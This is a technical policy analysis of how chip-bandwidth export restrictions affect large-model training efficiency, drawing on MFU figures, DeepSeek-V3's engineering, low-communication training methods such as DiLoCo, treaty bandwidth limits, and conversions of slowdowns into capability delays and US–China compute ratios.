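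Published figures can also show that a run used a different chip from the one a reader would assume. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) reports an average MFU of 32.9% for a mixture-of-experts model on up to 12,288 GPUs. The largest cluster reached 2.012 exaFLOPS, or 164 TFLOPS per GPU. If MFU there was close to the average, the chip's peak must be about 500 TFLOPS, which fits neither an A100 nor an H100. Treating this as an ordinary H100 run would put it in the wrong group in the bandwidth comparison.

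### Why the comparison favors restricted chips

Some differences between runs are random and would average out in a larger sample. Others probably make restricted chips look better than they are.

Developers choose what to publish, and a company that has just trained a model on inferior chips has more reason to report a high MFU than a low one. Companies can also choose whether to report a peak or an average. For *EngGPT2*, the peak was 31% and the average 21%, so comparing one run's peak with another's average could create a false gap of almost 50%. MFU also varies by training phase. In *EngGPT2*, it fell to between 8% and 14% in later phases with longer texts or other data, and Patel and Nishball report a fall from 41% to 38% when Meta extended Llama's text length to 131,072 tokens.

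Restricted clusters have also been small compared with the largest H100 clusters, and small clusters usually reach higher MFU. Export controls may be part of the reason these clusters are small. Zhao and colleagues say DeepSeek's network design could connect up to 16,384 GPUs, but that policy and regulatory constraints limited the deployment to just over 2,000. Export controls can therefore raise a company's MFU while reducing its total computing power.

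Differences in engineering skill and software can affect training speed more than the A800's NVLink cut plausibly could. *MiCS* (2022) compares two systems training the same 100-billion-parameter model on 512 A100s. Its own system reached 170 TFLOPS per GPU, while DeepSpeed ZeRO-3, a widely used alternative, reached 62. On 128 GPUs with 400 gigabits per second of networking, the new system also outperformed published results for Nvidia's Megatron software on servers with 1.6 terabits per second. An analyst who compared only those two clusters would wrongly conclude that a network with a quarter of the bandwidth trains models faster.

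Finally, engineers chose the models and layouts to suit the hardware. A published MFU from a restricted chip is therefore evidence of, at most, the residual penalty after those choices. It can't be used to work out how slowly a model designed for the H100 would have trained on that chip without changes.

Teams with unrestricted chips also adapt their designs to their hardware. The *GLM-130B* team configured its model to make the best use of its A100 servers. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts run on up to 512 B200s in which the engineers kept each group of experts inside one server so that its traffic could use NVLink. A reader therefore cannot assume that the restriction caused a bandwidth-saving layout on an H800, because the same team might have chosen a similar layout on an H100.

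These biases could hide a moderate penalty. They would have to be very large to hide a doubling of training time on the A800, since Skywork's MFU would then have been above 97% on an A100. For the H800, the reports show that a well-designed mixture-of-experts model can reach a respectable MFU, but not whether the same team would have been 0% or 30% faster with H100s.

### Accelerators designed in China

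Chips designed in China usually have no baseline for this comparison, which would be a version of the same chip with faster links and everything else unchanged. They differ from Nvidia chips in their arithmetic units, memory, network and software.

*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes how the software for Huawei's Ascend chips lags behind Nvidia's. Huawei introduced its software platform, CANN, in 2019, twelve years after Nvidia introduced CUDA. Developers often call CANN unstable and poorly documented, and Huawei has sent its own engineers to large customers to adapt their code and keep training systems running. Blablová and Rahman also report many defective chips and historically poor MFU in large Ascend clusters. Poor software lowers MFU, while unreliable hardware mainly causes more stoppages.

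The bandwidth figures for these chips are uncertain. Blablová and Rahman list the Ascend 910C's interconnect bandwidth as 540 GB/s in a table, while Huawei's specifications give 784 GB/s. Elsewhere in the article, they associate the chip with PCIe 4.0, at 64 GB/s, before describing Huawei's faster custom network. Some of the variation may come from different server designs. An analyst who used the wrong figure could start with a bandwidth estimate that is off by a factor of 12.

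The chip's usable arithmetic speed is also uncertain. Blablová and Rahman cite testing by DeepSeek in which the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance. They apply this to the H100's nominal peak and get 593 TFLOPS, or about 80% of the 910C's own peak. But they also report that H100s reach 700–750 TFLOPS in large matrix products. If the 60% compares achieved speeds, the 910C reached only 420–450 TFLOPS, less than 60% of its peak. Arithmetic that slow would lower MFU even with perfect links.

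*AsyncHZP* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports unusually detailed measurements from ByteDance on an "alternative AI accelerator", without naming the chip or its maker. Each chip has more than 300 TFLOPS of BF16 arithmetic, 64 gigabytes of memory and about 400 GB/s of bandwidth inside the server. The connection between servers runs at 200 gigabits per second, or 25 GB/s. These figures resemble those that Blablová and Rahman list for Huawei's Ascend 910B, so the chip may be a 910B, but this is only a guess.

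ByteDance compared conventional parallelism with its new method, which divides weights and gradients within small groups of chips and collects them while the chips calculate. All the tests used the same type of chip and a batch of 16 million tokens.

| Model | Chips | Maximum text length (tokens) | MFU, conventional | MFU, AsyncHZP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 9 billion | 256 | 32,000 | 33.8% | 40.4% |
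| Dense, 36 billion | 256 | 8,000 | 43.0% | 49.5% |
| Dense, 36 billion | 256 | 32,000 | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Dense, 36 billion | 256 | 128,000 | 28.8% | 33.6% |
| Dense, 36 billion | 1,024 | 32,000 | 36.1% | 42.2% |
| Mixture of experts, 100 billion | 384 | 32,000 | 24.6% | 27.1% |

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) varies from 24.6% to 49.5% with no change in the chip or its links, so no single value in that range can be the chip's bandwidth penalty. The conventional figure for 1,024 chips is calculated from the paper's scaling efficiency.

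The 25 GB/s network alone can't explain why the mixture-of-experts model had a lower MFU than DeepSeek-V3. An H100 with a 50 GB/s card can do about 20,000 operations in the time it takes to send one byte between servers, while ByteDance's chip can do about 12,000 if its peak is 300 TFLOPS. The ByteDance chip therefore has more network bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed than the H100. DeepSeek-V3 reached its higher MFU on H800s, which have the same less favorable ratio as the H100.

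Uneven workloads may also contribute to the loss on larger clusters. AsyncHZP's MFU fell from 46.3% to 42.2% when the cluster grew from 256 to 1,024 chips. Bai and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to texts of different lengths, which give some chips more attention work than others. Chips that finish early have to wait for the rest, and a faster network would not shorten that wait.

AsyncHZP's 19.5% throughput gain over tensor parallelism on the 9-billion-parameter model looks more like a bandwidth effect. Tensor parallelism sends more data as the number of tokens grows, while AsyncHZP's traffic depends only on the size of the weights. However, the 19.5% figure compares two methods on one chip. Both methods might speed up if the links were faster, and AsyncHZP might also beat tensor parallelism on an unrestricted chip.

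ByteDance's chips and the A800 both have 400 GB/s of bandwidth, but their links are laid out differently, which complicates the comparison. On ByteDance's chips, a direct link joins each pair in a group of eight. If the bandwidth is split evenly, any two chips share only about 57 GB/s. An operation that involves all eight chips can use every link at once, but splitting a layer over two chips leaves six of each chip's seven links idle. Nvidia's servers use switches that let a chip send at full speed to any other. Engineers who reduce tensor parallelism from eight-way to two-way to save traffic would therefore gain much less on ByteDance's chips than on A800s.

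Measuring a bandwidth penalty for these chips would require a test on one cluster, such as capping the network cards and repeating the same job with the same software. Comparing the resulting MFU with that of an Nvidia run can still help a buyer judge which system trains faster. Tokens per second per chip is a better measure for that purpose, because ByteDance gives the peak used in the MFU formula only as "300+". An MFU of 46.3% means 139 TFLOPS if the peak is 300, and 174 if it is the Ascend 910B's 376.

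## How much of the penalty engineering removes, and at what cost

DeepSeek-V3's developers have described how they adapted the model and software to the H800. Their figures are enough to put rough limits on the remaining penalty, although the model's published MFU doesn't show how much faster it would have trained on H100s. Most of the changes reduce traffic on the network between servers, which is as fast for an H800 as for an H100. Only the decision to train without tensor parallelism was clearly a response to the slower NVLink.

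### Training without tensor parallelism

Slower NVLink hurts tensor parallelism most, by 37% in the worked example of a dense model split eight ways. Zhao and colleagues therefore avoided it in training, but DeepSeek still sometimes uses it to shorten response times when serving users. Training used 16 pipeline stages of 128 GPUs each. Within a stage, each layer's 256 experts occupied 64 GPUs in eight servers, with four experts on each GPU, so every stage had room for two copies of its experts.

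Without tensor parallelism, each GPU has to hold unsplit attention weights and full-width activations, so DeepSeek had to save memory elsewhere. It recalculates the normalization results and some attention projections during the backward pass, and stores other activations in FP8. It keeps some of the optimizer's statistics in 16 bits and a running average of the weights in the server's main memory. It also puts the first and last layers on the same GPUs so they can share an embedding table. This approach was feasible because the H800 has as much memory as the H100. It might not be feasible on a chip with both slow links and little memory.

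### Cutting the expert traffic

DeepSeek's software sends a token to each server only once and leaves the rest of the delivery to NVLink. The model also limits each token to four servers, which reduces the traffic further. The router, the part of the model that assigns tokens to experts, scores every expert. It adds the two highest scores on each server, keeps the four servers with the highest sums, and picks the eight highest-scoring experts on them. The limit halves the network traffic for a token whose eight experts would otherwise be on eight different servers. If experts were equally likely to be chosen, a token's eight experts would be on 5.3 servers on average, so the usual saving is closer to a quarter.

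Sending tokens out in FP8 instead of BF16 saves a byte per number, but the results come back in BF16 because they need more precision. The table shows the effect of adding these changes one at a time, for the forward pass of one layer. Its figures leave out the shared expert and count the token's own server like any other.

| Method | Network transfers per token | Bytes per number, out and back | Network traffic per token (bytes) | Time at 40 GB/s (microseconds) |
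|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate transfer to each expert | 8 | 2 + 2 | 224,000 | 5.6 |
| One transfer per server | 5.3 on average | 2 + 2 | 148,000 | 3.7 |
| At most four servers | 4 | 2 + 2 | 112,000 | 2.8 |
| FP8 on the way out | 4 | 1 + 2 | 84,000 | 2.1 |

Together, the changes remove more than 60% of the network traffic, and even the H800's NVLink has spare capacity. DeepSeek calculates that NVLink can pass a token to 3.2 experts in a server in the time the network card takes to receive it. The model uses only two experts per server, so NVLink is busy for about 63% as long as the network card.

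Zhao and colleagues also tried to shrink the data sent on the return trip with their own number format, LogFMT. It takes 128 numbers at a time and stores the logarithm of each one's absolute value, rounded to evenly spaced steps between the group's smallest and largest logarithms. In tests on dense models with about 7 billion parameters, the 8-bit version gave better training accuracy than standard FP8 formats, and the 10-bit version did about as well as BF16.

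DeepSeek dropped the format anyway, because converting numbers during the exchange could add 50% to 100% overhead. The GPU calculates logarithms and exponentials too slowly, and the conversion uses too many of its registers, the small stores that hold values in use. An 8-bit return trip would have reduced the exchange from three bytes per number to two. If the overhead applies to the whole exchange, even 50% would cancel that gain, since 2 × 1.5 = 3.

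### Where a 19.9-second step goes

Even after these savings, DeepSeek reports that the expert traffic takes roughly as long as the computation, which agrees with the pencil-and-paper estimate. To overlap the two, it uses DualPipe, a pipeline schedule that pairs the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another. The schedule splits each pass into attention, sending tokens to the experts, the experts' computation, and collecting the results. It orders these steps so that one microbatch computes while the other exchanges data. Microbatches enter the pipeline from both ends to maintain a supply of forward and backward passes to pair.

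Zhao and colleagues timed the parts of a step on 2,048 H800s:

| Part of the step | Seconds | Share of step |
|---|---|---|
| Paired forward and backward passes | 13.95 | 70% |
| Forward pass alone | 1.13 | 6% |
| Backward pass alone, gradients of activations | 1.99 | 10% |
| Backward pass alone, gradients of weights | 0.48 | 2% |
| Idle pipeline time | 2.06 | 10% |
| Optimizer | 0.29 | 1% |
| Whole step | 19.93 | 100% |

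If communication takes as long as computation and DualPipe hides all of it during the paired phase, running the two one after the other would add about 14 seconds and make the step 70% longer. That is a large gain from software, but it doesn't measure the H800's penalty, because most of those 14 seconds would be spent waiting for the same network cards that an H100 cluster has.

Some communication probably remains exposed at the start and end of each step, when passes have no other pass to overlap with. The forward passes and activation gradients in those phases take 3.1 seconds. If half of that time is spent waiting for communication, the exposed communication takes about 1.6 seconds, or 8% of the step. Again, an H100 would mostly wait just as long.

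DualPipe also reduces idle pipeline time. For p stages, DeepSeek gives these formulas:

standard schedule: (p − 1) × (F + B)

ZB1P, an earlier improvement: (p − 1) × (F + B − 2W)

DualPipe: (p/2 − 1) × (FB + B − 3W)

Suppose a forward pass through one stage (F) takes one unit of time, a full backward pass (B) takes two, the weight-gradient part of the backward pass (W) takes one, and an overlapped forward and backward pass (FB) takes three. With 16 stages, the standard schedule idles for 45 units, ZB1P for 15 and DualPipe for 14. The standard schedule would therefore idle for about 6.6 seconds instead of DualPipe's 2.06, making the step 23% longer. ZB1P would idle for almost as little time as DualPipe, so DualPipe's main advantage is the overlap.

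The schedule needs two copies of the model's parameters. DeepSeek had enough memory for both because it had spread the experts over so many GPUs. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), later work found that the two-way feeding is unnecessary and that removing it also removes the need for the second copy.

### Limits on the residual penalty

The clearest remaining cost is the group of up to 20 processor blocks, out of 132 on each H800, that handle transfers instead of arithmetic. If an H100 needed none, its arithmetic would take only 112/132 as long during the paired phase:

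13.95 × 20 ÷ 132 = 2.1 seconds saved

The H100's step would then take 17.8 seconds, and the H800's slowdown would be 12%.

But an H100 would need some of these blocks too. They pass data between the network card and NVLink, copy it between buffers, add up the experts' results and convert number formats. Faster NVLink does not remove any of these jobs. When DeepSeek serves users, it leaves the exchange to the network cards, which avoids using processor blocks for transfers. The number of blocks a system needs therefore depends on software as well as bandwidth.

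| Assumption about the H100 | H100 step time (seconds) | H800 slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Same software, 20 blocks for communication | 19.9 | 0% |
| 10 blocks for communication | 18.8 | 6% |
| No blocks for communication | 17.8 | 12% |
| No blocks and no idle pipeline time | 15.8 | 26% |

The 26% figure deliberately overstates the H100's advantage. With faster NVLink, engineers might replace some pipeline stages with tensor parallelism, but a model this large would still need several stages, and tensor parallelism also adds waiting. The remaining penalty for this model seems most likely to be between zero and 6%, and a penalty above 12% would be surprising.

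These limits assume that the overlap works as well as DeepSeek describes. If the overlap works less well, the penalty may not be much larger, because most of the waiting would be for the network cards. The limits also leave out any gain from designing a different model for the H100.

### What MFU leaves out

DeepSeek wrote its training framework and communication programs from scratch. It says it divided the 20 blocks into ten channels, in which separate groups of threads send, forward and receive data. The software resizes each group as the load shifts. DeepSeek also used custom instructions in PTX, Nvidia's low-level programming language, and tuned the size of each piece of data so that transfers would interfere less with computation. The company has not published how many engineer-months this took, but it did release DeepEP, its software for expert traffic, so later developers can skip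 some of this work.

Testing the changes also used computing time. To check FP8, DeepSeek trained models of 16 and 230 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. The larger model needs 155 billion operations per token, so one run takes about 4% as much arithmetic as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. A comparison with BF16 takes two runs. DeepSeek would probably have wanted FP8 on H100s too, because it speeds up arithmetic. Still, a few tests of this size could use as much computing time as a residual penalty of several percent would add.

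The network is expensive, but little of its cost is due to the restriction. Zhao and colleagues describe the eight 400-gigabit cards in each server as compensation for the slower NVLink, but Nvidia's H100 server also has eight. They estimate that a network with two layers of switches costs about $4,400 per GPU, or $9 million for 2,048 GPUs. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU per hour, the pre-training run cost $5.3 million, but the network can serve many runs.

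The restriction also narrows the choice of model. DeepSeek-V3 could send each token to up to 13 routed experts, an average of 3.2 on each of four servers, before NVLink became the bottleneck. An H100 that reached 80% of its nominal NVLink speed could support 7.2 experts per server, or about 28 in total. DeepSeek chose eight, so the limit didn't constrain this model, but it might constrain a design with many more small experts. Very wide dense models, which usually rely on tensor parallelism, are less attractive on an H800 too.

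### Does limited routing make the model worse?

The four-server rule could lower quality by keeping tokens from the experts that suit them best. Only about 17% of the possible sets of 8 experts out of 256 fit on four servers, so if the router's preferences were random, the rule would change the selection for roughly five tokens in six. In practice, the model trains with the rule from the start, so experts that work well together can end up on the same server.

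A direct test would train the same model twice on the same data, with and without the limit. Zhao and colleagues say they checked the routing's effect on accuracy, first on small models and then with a little tuning at large scale, but they give no result. They do publish a figure for FP8, an accuracy loss below 0.25% compared with BF16, which DeepSeek considers within the normal variation between training runs.

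How much limited routing reduces the model's quality, if at all, is unknown, and a good final model doesn't rule out a loss. If the limit made the model need 3% more tokens, the extra training time would be about as large as the likely speed penalty. That time would be due to the H800's restricted bandwidth only if a team with H100s would have used a looser limit, which is doubtful because the network between H100 servers is no faster.

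### Dividing the model differently on Frontier

On some systems, adaptation makes a much larger difference. Frontier, a US supercomputer, uses AMD's MI250X, a GPU made of two dies that software treats as separate GPUs. The two dies exchange data at 200 GB/s, while connections between MI250Xs in a server run at 50 or 100 GB/s. The network provides 100 GB/s to each server of eight dies, half as much as in Nvidia's DGX A100.

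In *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning*, Xu, Shafi and colleagues (2025) started from ZeRO-3, a form of fully sharded data parallelism that collects weights from every server, and adapted an existing improvement, ZeRO++, to AMD's hardware. ZeRO++ compresses weights to 8 bits and gradients to 4 bits before sending them, and keeps a second copy of the weights inside each server for the backward pass. This cuts traffic between servers by three quarters. For a model with 20 billion parameters on 384 dies, arithmetic throughput per die rose by 40.5%.

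Their own method goes further by matching each kind of data to a connection. The two dies of one GPU share the weights, so the most frequent transfers use the fastest link. The eight dies of a server share the gradients, and the whole cluster shares the optimizer's data, which moves least often. This added up to 70.7% to the throughput of ZeRO++:

1.405 × 1.707 = 2.40

The same hardware trained the model 2.4 times as fast with the adapted software as with ZeRO-3, so training with ZeRO-3 took 140% longer.

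The method uses extra memory to gain this speed, much as TRANSIT used the servers' main memory to reduce network traffic. Each die holds half of the weights at two bytes per parameter, a compressed second copy and an eighth of the gradients, a total of 1.75 bytes per model parameter. A 20-billion-parameter model uses 35 of the die's 64 gigabytes. Xu and colleagues put the limit at about 36 billion parameters, where weights and gradients alone would nearly fill the memory. Loss curves with and without the compression looked similar over up to 14 billion tokens, which is a short test for models of 10 and 20 billion parameters.

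The 140% does not measure how much of the bandwidth penalty engineers removed, because there is no Frontier with faster links for comparison. ZeRO-3 was also a poor choice for this network, and the adapted software might well speed up an A100 cluster too. The remaining penalty could still be large, and the paper does not report MFU, which would help in judging it.

### Training that rarely synchronizes

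DiLoCo, a 2023 method, lets each replica train alone for many steps instead of averaging gradients after every step. It then averages the changes in the replicas' weights, and a second optimizer applies this average to a shared copy from which all replicas continue. Exchanging updates every 100 steps cuts total traffic by a factor of 100.

Each exchange still sends the whole model at once, so the peak load on the network stays high. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) also lets the replicas train without waiting for one another. A central program merges the updates that arrive in time, and a replica that has fallen behind catches up later.

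In one of the Google team's simulations, of a model with 5 billion parameters, conventional data parallelism needs 104 gigabits per second between sites to keep the chips computing 90% of the time. The new method needs 1.7 gigabits per second, or 0.43 if it compresses updates to 4 bits. The team also used the new method to train a 12-billion-parameter model with eight replicas in four regions of the United States. Training ran about as fast as with all the replicas in one data center, while conventional data parallelism over the same connections was more than 10 times slower. The team calls the comparison with conventional data parallelism somewhat contrived because it had not reserved extra bandwidth for either method.

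Others have trained larger models this way over the internet. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model with up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s. They used SparseLoCo, which sends only the largest changes and saves the rest for later rounds. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) also describes this method. An earlier project, INTELLECT-1, trained a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 H100s. In the table, "time computing" is the share of time not spent on exchanges, which differs from MFU.

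| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Steps between exchanges | Time computing | Benchmark averages, rare vs. conventional synchronization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 100 | 82.1% | No matched run |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 30 | 94.5% | No matched run |
| Douillard and colleagues, dense | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 24 | – | Text 69.8 vs. 70.1, images 58.8 vs. 58.7 |
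| Douillard and colleagues, mixture of experts | 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 24 | – | Text 67.9 vs. 68.4, images 55.1 vs. 54.9 |

The matched runs are the best evidence on quality, and they show losses of half a point or less. Douillard and colleagues found similar results for dense models of up to 9 billion parameters. They also mention a 2025 study in which a version of DiLoCo did worse than conventional training, and further training didn't close the gap.

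The evidence is much weaker for larger models. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 and Llama 2 70B scored 84.3. The two models also differ in data, training recipe and number of tokens, so we can't isolate the effect of rare synchronization by comparing their scores.

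Further savings do reduce model quality. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that more steps between exchanges make the model worse, because the replicas drift apart and their average becomes less useful. In the Google team's tests, compressing updates from 16 bits to 4 raised the error on held-out data by only 0.09%, but compressing them to 2 bits raised it by 32%. Covenant-72B did use 2 bits, helped by SparseLoCo's record of what it had not yet sent. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) instead lets replicas agree only approximately, which greatly increases the time spent computing. Its results are comparable to or nearly the same as DiLoCo's.

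Short tests can understate the penalty from compression. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated a tiny network with 22,000 parameters and 4-bit updates. After 40 rounds, the error was 1.8% higher than with a perfect link. After 640, it was 86% higher, because each replica slowly drifted from the central copy. The penalty disappeared when the central copy applied exactly the same rounded update as the replicas.

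None of this directly helps with slower NVLink. DiLoCo reduces traffic between replicas, but the chips within a replica still exchange data at every step. Conventional 16-bit training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimizer data. At that rate, a 72-billion-parameter model needs 1.15 terabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes in an H800 server, and one replica of a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 would need at least 134 H800s with fast connections between them.

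### How slow a link would have to be

Rarely synchronized training matters for proposals that would use slow links to stop large training runs altogether. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a treaty under which inspectors would check that data centers are only running models for users. Accelerators would sit in pods of 128, with fast links inside each pod and a very slow connection to the outside. Training across pods takes much more bandwidth than sending text in and out of them.

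They base their example on Llama 3.1 405B, whose gradients come to about 812 gigabytes. Its training took about 6.2 seconds per step, so conventional data parallelism needs:

812 GB ÷ 6.2 seconds = 131 GB/s in each direction, per pod

They then assume that an evader exchanges updates 100 times less often and compresses them 100-fold:

8.12 GB ÷ 620 seconds = 13.1 MB/s in each direction, per pod

A limit of 125 KB/s would make the exchange about 100 times too slow, but it would still allow the estimated 85 KB/s needed to process users' text.

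| | Per pod of 128, each way | Per accelerator, each way |
|---|---|---|
| H800 NVLink | – | 200 GB/s |
| H800 network cards | 6.4 TB/s | 50 GB/s |
| Conventional data parallelism | 131 GB/s | 1 GB/s |
| Rarely synchronized training, estimate | 13.1 MB/s | 102 KB/s |
| Proposed limit | 125 KB/s | 1 KB/s |

The H800 rule and this proposal both use slow links, but the H800 kept full-speed network cards, so a pod of H800s can send about 50 million times as much data to other pods as the proposal would allow. That pod has 49 times the bandwidth that even conventional data parallelism needs in this example.

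Covenant-72B offers a rough check on the 100-fold slowdown. For every 4,096 parameters, a participant sends 64 values of 14 bits each, including their positions:

72 billion × 64 ÷ 4,096 × 14 bits = 1.97 GB per exchange

At 125 KB/s, sending this update would take 4.4 hours. A pod of 128 H100s has about seven times the peak arithmetic throughput of eight B200s, so it could do the 30 steps between exchanges in about 3 minutes instead of 20. If a central server returned one merged update of the same size, training would take roughly 90 times as long. An evader could reduce that by training for longer between exchanges, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

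(The check uses the size of the data because the link speeds Lidin and colleagues report don't fit it. They give 70 seconds per exchange at 500 megabits per second, but receiving updates from 19 other participants would take about 10 minutes at that speed. The numbers would roughly agree if the speed were per GPU.)

Scher and Thiergart offer 125 KB/s only as an illustration. They guessed several key values, had no access to developers' private designs, and did not allow for future training methods. Their 100-fold compression figure comes from a study of fine-tuning, and they multiply it by the reduction from less frequent exchanges without evidence that the two effects multiply. They also found that an evader who used pipeline parallelism between pods instead would train about 2,000 times slower than Llama was trained, even with 100-fold compression.

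The limit would also hinder legitimate work. Loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days, so operators would need a switch that allows full speed at set times, perhaps once every 48 hours. Models that generate images or video might need more bandwidth than the limit allows. Inspectors would have to visit and install cameras to check that nobody had added a hidden connection, because 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for distributed training.

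Scher and Thiergart also warn that slow links would do little to slow training that consists mostly of generating data. A pod can generate text at full speed under the limit, because only the finished text has to leave it. Reinforcement learning already comes close to this case, since generation takes two-thirds or more of the time in published measurements.

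## Converting lost efficiency into lost capability

To judge how much a slowdown matters, an analyst has to convert it into lost training compute, and then estimate how much worse or later the resulting model would be. The last step is the least certain, because different assumptions about the pace of AI progress can change the result by a factor of five.

### From throughput to delay

Suppose a developer loses 20% of its throughput and cannot extend its deadline or add chips. It can then do only 80% of the planned arithmetic. Doing all of it would take 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much time or 1.25 times as many chips.

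A scaling law converts the missing arithmetic into a change in the model's error. DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022 with its model Chinchilla. For a dense model with N parameters and D training tokens, it predicts:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and 1.69 is the part that no amount of training can remove. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens. With 20% less arithmetic, the same model could process only 12.5 trillion:

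15.6 trillion tokens: 1.69 + 0.046 + 0.083 = 1.819

12.5 trillion tokens: 1.69 + 0.046 + 0.088 = 1.824

The loss rises by 0.3%. If Meta had known about the shortfall in advance, it could have trained a slightly smaller model on more tokens, and the loss would have risen slightly less. DeepMind fitted the law to much smaller models, so the result is an extrapolation. It is also hard to interpret, since a difference of 0.005 in loss is of little use for predicting whether a model can fix a bug or prove a theorem.

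A delay is easier to interpret. It is the time that normal progress takes to make up for the lost compute:

delay in days = 365 × ln(1 + slowdown) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a 25% slowdown causes a delay of 365 × ln 1.25 ÷ ln 4.5 = 54 days. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year and compute doesn't grow, the delay is 74 days. If both grow at these rates, effective compute (arithmetic adjusted for better algorithms) grows 13.5-fold a year and the delay is 31 days.

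Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models released up to December 2025 allow a check on these rates. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5.0 × 10²⁶, which is growth of 3.9-fold a year. But the rate depends heavily on which models are compared. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month after Grok 4, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at only 6.6 × 10²⁵, which is growth of 1.6-fold a year from GPT-4. Epoch AI labels its figures for both Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

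In the same data, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 clearly outperformed the original GPT-4 with about a sixth of the training compute, so algorithmic efficiency improved at least 2.5-fold a year.

| What grows | Growth per year | Delay from a 6% slowdown (days) | From 12% | From 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, round figure | 4.5-fold | 14 | 28 | 54 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, round figure | 3-fold | 19 | 38 | 74 |
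| Both round figures | 13.5-fold | 8 | 16 | 31 |
| Training compute, GPT-4 to Grok 4 | 3.9-fold | 16 | 30 | 60 |
| Training compute, GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 1.6-fold | 45 | 88 | 173 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3 | At least 2.5-fold | At most 23 | At most 45 | At most 89 |
| Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 rates together | At least 9.8-fold | At most 9 | At most 18 | At most 36 |

Faster progress shortens the delay, because the developer makes up the same loss sooner. The calculation should therefore use the restricted developer's own growth rate. A company that can't get more chips can't count on growth in compute, so one of the algorithmic rows applies to it.

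For a single run, the developer can simply train for longer. A 90-day run with a 25% slowdown finishes 22.5 days late, and the model is as good as planned. That delay is less than half of the 54 days in the first row, but it keeps the developer's chips busy, so the next run or some other experiment has to wait. The longer figures are therefore better estimates for a company that always uses all its chips.

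### Training compute and benchmark scores

Total training compute doesn't predict a model's capability well. Bandwidth penalties should predict it much worse, because they differ far less between models than compute does. The table compares training compute with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
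|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 (beta) | April 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 139.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as Grok 3 with roughly one-ninetieth of the compute. Alibaba's Qwen3 gained six points in three months with no change in its estimated compute. Much of this variation probably comes from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions, and some from data quality.

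A second set of figures from Epoch AI helps convert a delay into points. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. One month therefore corresponds to about 2 points. At the combined rate, a 25% slowdown causes a delay of 31 days, which lowers the score by about 2 points, and a 6% slowdown lowers it by about half a point. The confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from 142.8 to 147.0, so even a 2-point loss would be hard to see in a single model's score.

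### Chip numbers

The number of chips a country has varies much more than the speed lost to bandwidth limits. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress, estimates how much AI computing power the United States and China would each acquire in 2026. It argues against selling China the B30A, a planned Nvidia chip with about half the performance of the flagship B300.

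IFP expects US companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and Chinese companies 167,000. It assumes that the United States gets 75% of the US-made chips that don't go to China, and other countries the rest. If no chips reach China, the ratio is:

0.75 × 6.89 million ÷ 167,000 = 31

If smugglers divert 4% of US production from other buyers to China, China gets 276,000 more B300-equivalents, which is more than it makes itself. The US advantage then falls to 11.2. The third column of the table shows what a 20% throughput loss on every Chinese chip would add, and the last column converts IFP's ratio into a delay, assuming 4.5-fold growth.

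| Scenario for 2026 | US compute ÷ Chinese compute | Ratio if every Chinese chip loses 20% | Delay from IFP's ratio (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports banned, no smuggling | 31 | 39 | 27 |
| Exports banned, 4% smuggled | 11.2 | 14 | 19 |
| Conservative B30A sales | 4.0 | 5.0 | 11 |

The throughput loss adds 54 days in every row, while moving from one row to the next changes the delay by about eight months. In IFP's most aggressive export scenario, which includes sales of comparable chips from all US companies, China would acquire 1.1 times as much computing power as the United States.

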